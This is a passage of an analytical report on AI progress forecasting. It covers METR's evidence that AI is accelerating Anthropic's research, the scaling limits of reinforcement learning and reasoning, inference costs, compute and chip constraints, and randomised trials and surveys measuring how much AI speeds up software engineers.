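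Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports another concern, METR's warning that growth in the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would make any later acceleration look larger than it was. The index also mostly covers tasks that are easy to check. Outsiders cannot examine much of the evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

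Unlike the change in 2024, this acceleration began around the time coding agents became useful. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, and attributes most of the current speed-up to AI. The dates alone do not prove that AI is the main cause, and METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when researchers had just begun using the better agents. A larger model such as Mythos Preview could also produce a jump even if compute was growing at its usual rate.

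The public index has risen since September too. Globaia puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November, at the top of the range that Epoch AI's trend predicted for that month. That is a gain of about 19 points a year since GPT-5 in August 2025, compared with 14 on the earlier trend. The two rates are hard to compare because the index was recalculated, and one record could be a temporary jump. If AI is speeding up its own development, later models should move further above the old trend, whereas after a single jump they would stay above it but rise at about the old rate.

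## Whether gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can continue

AI progress sped up around the time companies began scaling reinforcement learning and letting models reason for longer, so forecasts depend partly on how much further they can scale both. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) that the cheap gains are nearly over, because companies could scale reinforcement learning so quickly only while they spent very little on it. Critics reply that his reinforcement learning figures are based on limited data and that the cost of a given capability falls quickly. Public data showed no slowdown by September 2026, but growth in compute could still slow before 2030.

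### How reasoning models work

Developers train reasoning models through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before answering, and over many rounds of training this text becomes longer and more useful. Users can then use more inference compute by letting the trained model reason for longer.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, reported that the model's accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose smoothly with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute used for reasoning. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, matched o1 within months. According to the online tutorial notes *Reasoning Models*, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME and o1 79.2%. R1-Zero, a version that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked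 examples, scored 71.0%.

Ord estimated how quickly accuracy rises from OpenAI's published charts:

| Models | Compute increased | Factor | Accuracy on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Inference | 100x | about 20% to 80% |
| o1 | Reinforcement learning | 100x | about 33% to 66% |
| o1 and o3 | Reinforcement learning | 10,000x | about 26% to 88% |

Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points with each tenfold increase in inference compute and by about 16 with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. Anthropic's first reasoning model gained about as much from longer reasoning as o1 did. These trends cannot continue up to 100%, and on some other benchmarks accuracy levels off earlier or rises more slowly.

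### Ord's argument about the low base

On these charts, accuracy improves half as fast with reinforcement learning as with inference compute. Ord concludes that matching a given increase in inference compute takes the square of that increase in reinforcement learning, so matching 100 times the inference compute takes 10,000 times the reinforcement learning. Consistent with this, o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same accuracy.

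Ord then compares this with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Earlier research suggests that a similar gain would take about 1,000 times the inference compute, which by his rule corresponds to 1,000,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. He calls this an educated guess.

Despite these poor returns, scaling up reinforcement learning was still good value while it made up a tiny share of the total training cost. The table shows the cost of a tenfold increase from different starting points, with the cost of pretraining set to 1.

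| Reinforcement learning before | Total before | Total after a tenfold increase | Growth in total training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09x |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8x |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5x |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2x |

Under Ord's rule, every row brings the same benefit, equivalent to letting the model write about three times as much reasoning. To get it, a company needs 9% more training compute in the top row and nine times as much in the bottom row.

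In November 2025, Ord estimated that companies had already scaled reinforcement learning about 1,000,000-fold while at most doubling their total training cost. Another 1,000,000-fold increase would multiply the total cost by nearly as much. For xAI's Grok 4, that would mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips it was trained on with five data centres as large as the original, and using five years of the world's electricity. Ord expected that another 10- or 100-fold increase might bring one or two more jumps beyond GPT-5 before cheap scaling ended.

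Ord's estimates of how much companies spend on reinforcement learning have a weak basis, because companies rarely publish the amounts. The main public evidence that any company was spending as much on it as on pretraining was a chart in xAI's launch video for Grok 4. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had nearly reached that point.

In *How far can reasoning models scale?*, Epoch AI also expects a slowdown once reinforcement learning compute catches up with overall training compute, after which both would grow about 4x a year. A tenfold increase would then take 20 months, compared with the roughly seven months between OpenAI's announcement of o1 and its release of o3. Gains from this source would therefore continue at roughly a third of the earlier pace.

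If companies instead rely on longer reasoning, they pay for it every time someone uses the model. Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model that Anthropic probably built it from. Reinforcement learning slightly improved its answers at the same length, but most of the gain came from enabling the model to benefit from reasoning about 30 times longer. He worries that companies may be losing the ability to turn extra compute into greater intelligence rather than more time to think.

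Despite this argument, Ord does not rule out early dates. In *Broad Timelines*, he gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

### Whether the poor returns will last

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes through longer outputs, but it doubts the 10,000x figure. The estimate uses slopes read from a few points on company charts, and scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders cannot see.

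Better methods could also steepen the slope. In one study, a newer form of reinforcement learning improved results more than twice as steeply as an older method called GRPO. If o1's curve became twice as steep, matching a 100-fold increase in inference compute would take 100 times as much reinforcement learning instead of 10,000 times. The study used far less compute than o1 or o3, so the same improvement might not occur at their scale. But OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it cost so little, so some improvement since then is likely.

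Epoch AI adds that since o3, companies have put much of their effort into training on new kinds of work. A curve for one mathematics competition cannot show the gains from that training. A company's models could gain little more from extra training on AIME problems while still improving quickly at operating software or finding security flaws.

Since Ord wrote, growth has not slowed in METR's time horizons (as of spring 2026) or the Epoch Capabilities Index (as of September). This is evidence against an immediate return to the pace of progress before reasoning models. It does not refute Ord, who allowed for one or two more jumps. A larger pretraining run may also explain some of the gains, particularly in Claude Mythos Preview.

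### What a task costs

Rising inference costs matter most if AI becomes more expensive than the people it could replace. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), divided the cost of running a model on a task by the hours a person would need to do it. Using a chart from METR, he put the cost of human software engineers at $120 an hour. At their most economical task lengths, AI agents cost from $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to $40 an hour (o3).

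The hourly cost rose steeply as models approached the limit of what they could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full time horizon of an hour and a half, where it would fail half the time. Ord concluded that time horizons might be growing beyond what businesses could afford to use. But the chart covered few models, and he suspected that its estimated prices for OpenAI's models were several times too high.

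Greenblatt argues in *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* that a larger bill often reflects only a larger task. For example, an older model might do an hour of work for $3 that a person would do for $100, and a newer model might do ten hours of work for $30 that a person would do for $1,000. The bill is ten times larger, but AI still costs 3% as much as the person. If the newer model needed $30 for the original one-hour task, AI would be losing its price advantage. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 resembled the first case, though he illustrated the argument with invented data.

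Redwood Research later found supporting evidence in METR's results, though this is only one analysis of one benchmark. Wiblin reports that the cost of completing the tasks stayed at around 3% of the human cost even as the tasks got longer. Models wrote hundreds or thousands of times as much reasoning as they had several years earlier, mainly because they were doing more substantial work. The 3% figure can be consistent with Ord's much higher ones, since he focused on the longest tasks each model could manage.

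If AI costs 3% as much as a person, companies could let it think for roughly 30 times as long before losing the price advantage. Wiblin calls this a one-off opportunity with diminishing returns. As an example of poor but useful returns, Greenblatt suggests that eight times the inference compute might double the time horizon on tasks that are easy to check. A 30-fold increase would then lengthen horizons about threefold, which equals six or seven months of progress if horizons double every four months.

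AI may cost relatively more on messy work. A commenter on Greenblatt's post points out that engineers spend much of their time figuring out what a task requires, using knowledge of the product and its users. An AI without that knowledge may try many wrong approaches, so its costs could grow faster than the length of the task. But a contributor to *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* doubts that a task twice as long is worth only twice as much. If customers will pay disproportionately more for finished long projects, companies can afford a higher cost per hour.

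High costs may also be temporary. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. After accounting for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, Epoch AI estimates that the cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. It roughly estimates that, across different tasks, the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls 5- to 10-fold each year. At the tenfold rate, a $50,000 task would cost $500 after two years.

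Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, helps make this possible. *Reasoning Models* reports that a 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on AIME after training on DeepSeek-R1's output, compared with 47.0% when trained directly with reinforcement learning. But distilled models tend to be less reliable outside benchmarks, so Epoch AI warns that its estimate may overstate the savings on real work.

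Prices could fall because companies accept smaller profits or chips get cheaper, not only because models need less computation. Smaller profits do not seem to be the explanation at Anthropic, where Wiblin reports that the gross margin on serving models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026. Cheaper chips can explain only a small part of a 5- to 10-fold fall in prices, because the cost of compute has historically fallen by about 30% a year, or about 1.4-fold.

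### Gains without written reasoning

Another way to test whether progress comes mainly from longer answers is to stop models from writing any reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) estimates that Astra, when made to answer immediately, could succeed half the time at tasks that take people about 15 to 40 minutes, with a plausible range from 8 minutes to an hour. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes, with a range from under a minute to about an hour. In an earlier study, *Think Fast*, the same researchers had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

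The figure for Astra depends heavily on the researchers' assumptions. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to locate its limit. Using only the 31 short-answer benchmarks gave an estimated horizon of 2.5 hours. The researchers thought this was too high, so they added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. That lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. Removing the benchmarks that Astra had nearly mastered instead gave about 9 minutes. A commenter questioned the assumption that Astra would fail the imaginary benchmarks, but the researchers considered it implausible that Astra could do such long tasks without written reasoning.

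The underlying scores are firmer evidence because they need no imaginary tasks:

| Test, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, visual puzzles | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2, harder puzzles | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, with an average gain of 19.5 percentage points. The researchers gave Astra a different instruction to discourage hidden reasoning, but they doubt this affected the comparison. These gains suggest that companies can still improve models in ways other than letting them think for longer.

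The test does not identify the cause. Epoch AI noted in February that models' ability to reason without writing out their steps was improving exponentially, apparently not because of reinforcement learning, and that further gains might require larger models. If the same is true of Astra, its gains are stronger evidence for returns from pretraining than for continued returns from reinforcement learning. Larger models usually cost more per token, so some of the cost would remain even if their answers were shorter.

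Written reasoning still matters for long tasks. METR measured its longest time horizon, about 17 hours, when models could reason and use tools. The two tests use different tasks, so the ratio between their results does not precisely measure how much reasoning helps.

### What happens if compute grows more slowly

More efficient methods do not remove the need for compute, because researchers also use it to develop those methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of this dependence. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute:

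growth in horizon = *γ* × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

Here *γ* is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Growth in algorithmic efficiency depends in turn on compute for experiments:

growth in algorithmic efficiency = (*λ* ÷ *β*) × growth in experimental compute

A higher *λ* means that experiments speed up research more, and a higher *β* means that new ideas become harder to find more quickly. As ideas become harder to find, steady progress requires ever more experiments. If experimental and training compute grow at the same rate, the formulas combine to give

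growth in horizon = *γ* × (1 + *λ* ÷ *β*) × growth in compute

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon. For example, if compute grew twofold a year instead of fourfold, a horizon that had been doubling every four months would double every eight.

The researchers applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability the delay would be seven years. Higher reliability takes longer to reach, so more of the remaining progress would happen after the slowdown.

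The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which includes models of several sizes built with similar methods, provide some support for the model. Horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families. After Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for how efficiently each model used its training compute, a single slope explained about 95% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark. The trend flattened slightly for the largest models, and they do not consider the evidence decisive.

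A larger problem is that the model assumes horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Since 2024 they have doubled much faster, without clear evidence that compute growth sped up to match. Gains from reinforcement learning that took little compute could explain the difference, in which case the older rate might return, as Ord expects. Alternatively, companies may have found ways to get more from each increase in compute.

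The published delays are also out of date because of the faster growth. The table starts from METR's 17 hours in April 2026 and assumes that compute growth halves in January 2028. A working month is again 167 hours, and a working year is 2,000.

| Doubling time before 2028 | Milestone at 50% reliability | No slowdown | With slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | One working month | May 2027 | May 2027 | None |
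| 4 months | One working year | July 2028 | February 2029 | 7 months |
| 7 months | One working month | March 2028 | May 2028 | 2 months |
| 7 months | One working year | April 2030 | July 2032 | 27 months |

The one-month milestone now comes before the slowdown or shortly after it, so slower compute growth barely delays it. The compute slowdown delays longer horizons much more, especially if progress has already returned to the older rate.

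The model also assumes that experimental compute, not labour, limits research on better algorithms. If AI researchers could make much better use of the same compute, progress might continue despite a slowdown, or even become self-sustaining. Whitfill and colleagues exclude that possibility from their forecast.

### Chips, power and money before 2030

Chip production may be hard to expand quickly. Wiblin reports that the world's available AI compute is tripling each year, while the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only 20%. Better chips and using more of these machines for AI can fill the gap for now, but manufacturers cannot keep moving capacity to AI once little remains for other products.

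If the number of machines grew by 20% a year and each produced chips with 1.5 times as much computing power as the year before, compute would grow 1.8x a year. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, slowing compute growth from 3x to 1.8x a year would lengthen a four-month doubling time to about seven and a half months. The 1.5x is an assumption, and faster chip improvement would lengthen the doubling time less.

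Demand for AI chips already exceeds supply. The price of renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose 50% in the months after AI agents became popular in December 2025. Wiblin takes this as a sign that AI's usefulness is growing faster than the supply of chips. The higher price also makes each training run and each long answer more expensive than if chip prices had kept falling.

Electricity could also become a limit. If training compute grows fourfold a year for four years, the largest run will use 256 times as much compute. Even if the energy efficiency of chips grows 1.5-fold a year, that run would need about 50 times as much electricity. Developers could spread the run over a longer period or several sites, but longer runs would delay new models.

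Companies need revenue to pay for this growth. Wiblin puts AI capital spending at about $600 billion in 2026 and estimates that the data centres will have to bring in a similar amount each year to earn a good return. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for a combined annualised revenue of over $200 billion by the end of the year. Investment in the largest training runs has grown 2.5x a year. If total AI capital spending grew at that rate from 2026, it would reach about $23 trillion in 2030, so it will almost certainly have to grow more slowly. Companies could still expand their largest runs faster than total spending for a time by giving them a bigger share of the chips they already own, but this would leave less compute for experiments and customers.

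## How much faster AI makes software engineers

In late 2026, AI probably made engineers at the leading AI companies between 1.5 and 4 times as productive, but nobody has published a direct measurement. The available figures range from a slowdown in early 2025 to a 17-fold rise in lines of code. They differ largely because researchers measured different things, such as hours per task, lines of code and finished products.

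### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

Randomised trials are the strongest evidence, because chance decides when people use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for METR with 16 experienced programmers. They worked on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and contribute to. On average, they had five years' experience of their project, which had over a million lines of code.

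The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and random assignment decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude models from early 2025. Because they chose the tasks before the assignment, writing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces with AI could not make it seem more useful.

| | Time per task with AI | Equivalent speed |
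|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 1.64x |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 1.61x |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less | 1.32x |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 1.25x |
| Measured result | 19% more | 0.84x |

The programmers still believed afterwards that AI had saved them time. Their estimate of their speed was about 1.5 times their measured speed (1.25 ÷ 0.84).

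Screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. AI slowed them most on the tasks they knew best, where they needed the least help.

AI's effect on speed depends heavily on the setting. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier trial in which programmers were asked to build a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as people type, took 56% less time, making them 2.3 times as fast. Becker and colleagues object that this task was unlike most software work and probably resembled the AI's training data.

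The tools have changed so much that the 2025 result is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of speed. The gap between perceived and measured speed is still relevant, because the highest recent estimates of how much AI speeds up coding come from engineers' own reports.

### Why the follow-up probably came out too low

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that, with AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time and the new ones 4% less. The AI Futures Project cites these results as speedups of 1.2x and 1.04x. Both estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals that include a 9% slowdown.

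METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks in case they were randomly assigned to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two.

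A trial can greatly understate the speedup from AI if developers leave out the tasks on which it would help most. Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5% of the time, and one 20-hour task that AI would cut to two hours. All nine tasks take 36 hours without AI and 17.2 hours with it, a speedup of 2.1x. If she leaves the long task out of the trial, the measured speedup is only 1.05x.

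The bias may not be that large, since METR believes only a minority of developers and tasks were missing. But the missing developers were probably the most enthusiastic users, whose habits may be closest to those of engineers at AI companies. Some developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an AI agent ran.

### One company's attempt to double its output

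Researchers who study real output don't have to persuade people to give up AI, but the people who use AI most may differ from their colleagues in other ways. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that colleagues normally review before merging.

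Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of other changes at the company.

To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers measured how much each developer's output changed after they started using it, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI and kept growing with use.

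The estimated effect depends on the method. A simpler analysis that treats the effect as a single step gives an average of 1.42x. Two methods that compare AI users only with people who had not yet started using it give 1.14x and 1.18x, neither statistically significant by the usual standard. He et al. think these two methods understate a gain that builds over time.

The developers do not seem to have reached the target by gaming it. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas splitting work into more pull requests would have made it smaller. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. AI helped much more in newer parts of the codebase, where output rose by 44%, than in parts created before 2022, where it rose by a statistically insignificant 12%. This fits the slowdown that METR found on mature projects.

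Reviewing became the bottleneck. The company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of human reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review made up for much of this decline.

Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, so there is no sign of a sudden fall in quality. But the study could not detect slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. If lighter review has let such problems build up, part of the gain will disappear later.

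He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending. The bound may not apply to Anthropic or OpenAI, whose engineers can use new models before anyone else.

### From lines of code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. A comparison with apparent non-users from the same year would have been less reliable, because some might have been using AI privately.

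The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version of the software packaged for users.

| Measure | Output with AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
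| Releases | 1.3x |

The gain shrinks at almost every step towards a finished product. Demirer and colleagues explain this by the human work still needed at each stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and that human work. An elasticity this low means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. For a single stage where code and human effort matter equally, it corresponds to

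output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human effort both start at 1 and have equal weights, doubling the code raises output by only 21%. Unlimited code raises it by no more than 26%, unless people also do more or AI takes over some of their work. The equal weights are an illustrative assumption. Other weights also give a ceiling, which is higher if human effort matters less and lower if it matters more.

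The number of new apps rose on three of the four marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in the three months after release did not rise on any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them.

Releases are an imperfect measure of how much AI speeds up work inside an AI company, because much of the company's code runs experiments or trains models and doesn't need to be released to customers. The GitHub data also leave out most internal software. The true gain for AI researchers could therefore be well above 1.3x.

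The study is more useful for interpreting Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per engineer. On GitHub, agents that work alongside developers increased lines of code by 741%, or 8.4-fold, but pull requests by only 65% and releases by only 20%. Anthropic's engineers and projects differ from those in the study, but an eightfold rise in code can accompany a productivity gain of less than 2x.

### What engineers say about their own work

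In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, about their gains from AI. It asked separately about speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more useful their work had become to them or their employer). The median answer for speed was 3x. Three differently worded questions about value gave medians between 1.4x and 2x.

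The sample was far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, while its own staff and contacts responded much more often. METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have corrected, or overcorrected, for the overconfidence found in the 2025 trial.

METR also examined the seven people who claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more value questions. It could inspect the public work of two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only one of the seven seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, and METR suspected that even this person had gained more in quantity than in value.

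Anthropic's staff surveys gave higher figures, rising from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. METR suspects that respondents estimate the speedup on the work they did with AI rather than on the work they would have done without it, which would inflate their answers. The surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 also had fewer than 20 respondents each.

Anthropic's staff also believe that Claude's code is now as good as their own. Wiblin points out that this is another impression from a survey. He adds that beyond a certain amount, extra code is worth little to a company.

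Greenblatt, who doubts the 4x, privately estimated 1.7x for all the labour that goes into AI research. The two numbers would be compatible if the 4x applied only to coding. Suppose coding took up 55% of researchers' time and AI made it four times faster without helping with anything else. The same work would then take

0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.59

of the original time, a speedup of 1.7x. But Anthropic asked research staff about their output as a whole, so the estimates do conflict.

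### Why the estimates disagree

| What researchers measured | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time on preselected tasks, mature projects | Early 2025 | 0.84x |
| Time on preselected tasks, more varied projects | Late 2025 to early 2026 | 1.04x to 1.2x |
| Pull requests at one company, adjusted | April 2026 | 1.46x |
| Pull requests at one company, unadjusted | April 2026 | 2.09x |
| Commits on GitHub | 2022 to 2026 | 2.8x |
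| Releases on GitHub | 2022 to 2026 | 1.3x |
| Self-reported value | Spring 2026 | 1.4x to 2x |
| Self-reported speed | Spring 2026 | 3x |
| Anthropic staff's estimate of their output | Spring 2026 | 4x |
| Merged code per Anthropic engineer, compared with 2024 | Spring 2026 | 8x |

Several of these could be accurate at once, because AI changes which tasks people attempt. For example, an engineer who used to finish ten four-hour tasks in a 40-hour week might finish them in 30 hours with AI. She might then spend the other ten hours on data dashboards that would have taken 100 hours by hand, but are worth only as much to her team as four of her usual tasks.

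A trial that used only her original ten tasks would measure a speedup of 1.33x. The value of her week has risen from ten tasks' worth to 14, or 1.4x. But the whole week's work would have taken 140 hours without AI, which gives a speedup of 3.5x. Her line count might have risen even more if the dashboards needed a lot of code.

That pattern resembles the one in METR's survey, where people reported much larger gains in speed than in value. METR had expected an even wider gap. In its example, spending half a day on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI makes the whole week look 3.9 times faster.

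Value is the more relevant quantity for the forecast that extrapolates coding uplift, because dashboards that nobody would otherwise have built bring an AI company closer to automating its programming only if they are useful. Measurements based on tasks chosen in advance can err in the other direction, since they leave out valuable work that people attempt only because AI has made it easier.

### Whether a constant bias would matter

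The AI Futures Project accepts that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that the trend is still informative unless the bias has been growing significantly. One can test this argument by assuming different errors in the two surveys and recalculating how quickly uplift minus one doubled.

| Assumed error | True uplift at first | True uplift seven months later | Doubling time |
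|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25x | 4x | 2.0 months |
| Staff doubled the extra output both times | 1.13x | 2.5x | 2.0 months |
| Staff overstated their total speed by 20% both times | 1.04x | 3.3x | 1.2 months |
| Accurate at first; later doubled the extra output | 1.25x | 2.5x | 2.7 months |
| Accurate at first; later said 4x when the truth was 1.7x | 1.25x | 1.7x | 4.7 months |

The argument holds up well if staff exaggerate by a constant factor. The doubling time stays the same if they exaggerate the extra output, and it is shorter if they exaggerate their total speed, because the true starting point was then closer to no uplift.

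If the error is as large as the one in METR's first trial, though, there is no doubling time to extrapolate. The first survey's 1.25x would then mean a true speed of 0.84x, so uplift minus one would be negative, and doubling a negative number never makes it positive. The second survey would still imply about 2.7x, so AI would have gone from slowing people down to speeding them up a great deal.

A growing bias is a more serious problem, and there are good reasons to expect one. As AI improves, people use it for more work that would have been impractically slow by hand, so reported speed rises faster than value. They also have less recent experience of working without AI for comparison. Correcting for a growing bias could lengthen the doubling time from two months to nearly five, as the last row of the table shows. Kokotajlo estimates five months, so his forecast already allows for a bias of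 about that size.

The uplift in the first survey was so small that even a modest error in it would change the estimated doubling time a lot. If the starting figure should have been 1.5x instead of 1.25x, and the final 4x was accurate, the doubling time would be 2.7 months.

METR's survey provides a separate check, because the same people answered the same question about different dates. Their median estimate of value was 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026. Uplift minus one therefore rose from 0.3 to 1, doubling about every seven months. They expected 2.5x by March 2027, which would lengthen the doubling time to 20 months.

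These answers rely on memory and guesswork, and most respondents did not work at leading AI companies. Still, the answers suggest that value has grown more slowly than the Anthropic surveys imply. Using seven months instead of five would move Kokotajlo's simplified forecast for Automated Coder about eight months later.

### A range for late 2026

A defensible estimate of the uplift for engineers at the leading AI companies is 1.5x to 4x, most likely 2x to 3x. The lower end is close to the adjusted pull-request estimate and the lowest of METR's survey medians, both of which describe spring 2026. Better models have come out since, so the uplift would be below 1.5x only if those models added almost nothing or the spring estimates were too high even for these companies.

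The upper end starts from Anthropic's figure of 4x. Reducing it by the exaggeration in METR's first trial gives 2.7x for the spring, and if the extra output doubled once more by the end of the year, the speedup would be a little over 4x. METR's November estimate of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress is another reason to doubt the lower end, because coding is only one part of research.

For professional developers elsewhere, a speedup of 1.2x to 2x is a more reasonable estimate, because they are more likely to work on old code and fewer of them have unlimited access to the best models.

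An AI company could narrow the range of estimates by running a trial on its own engineers. Managers would choose the tasks and rate their value in advance. The company would then randomly assign each engineer to work for a few weeks with the newest model, a year-old model or no AI, and managers would judge the results without knowing which the engineer had used. METR has suggested several features of such a trial, including fixed tasks, shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay, and randomizing by developer instead of by task.

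The trial would not have to be very large to distinguish an uplift of 1.5x from one of 4x. A task takes 67% of its usual time at 1.5x and 25% at 4x, a difference of 42 percentage points, while METR's confidence interval for its 47 new developers was only 24 points wide. Persuading engineers to accept random assignment would be harder. More of them would probably agree to use a year-old model than to use none, and comparing that model with a current one would directly measure how much uplift had grown in a year.

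## Whether faster coding makes AI improve faster

Faster coding speeds up AI research only as much as coding was holding it back. Suppose a research team spends 30% of its time on coding, and AI makes that part four times faster. The same research then takes

0.70 + 0.30 ÷ 4 = 0.775

of the original time, so research as a whole becomes about 1.3 times faster. Even instant coding would make it only 1.43 times faster, because the other 70% of the work would take as long as before.

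| Share of research time spent on coding | Coding 2x faster | 4x faster | 20x faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18x | 1.29x | 1.40x | 1.43x |
| 50% | 1.33x | 1.60x | 1.90x | 2.00x |
| 70% | 1.54x | 2.11x | 2.99x | 3.33x |

The effect on AI progress is smaller still, because some of that progress comes from larger training runs. If better algorithms account for 42% of the growth in effective compute, research that goes 1.3 times as fast makes AI improve only about 12% faster.

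These figures assume that the rest of the work stays the same. In practice, faster coding lets a team try experiments it would have skipped, and AI also helps with tasks other than coding. But further gains from speeding up coding alone shrink quickly. After the fourfold speedup in the first row, coding takes up less than 10% of the remaining time, so doubling its speed again would save only about 5%.

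### What research needs besides code

Researchers usually have to train models to find out whether an idea works. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs used 10%. If AI cuts the time needed to write an experiment's code from a day to five minutes, the engineer still has to wait for chips and then for the experiment to finish.

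Wiblin infers from the Mythos Preview system card that Anthropic considers compute much more important to its research than the number of staff. A survey in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* also suggests that compute matters more. OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's compute, and separately how much of its staff, they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of the compute and 40% of the staff.

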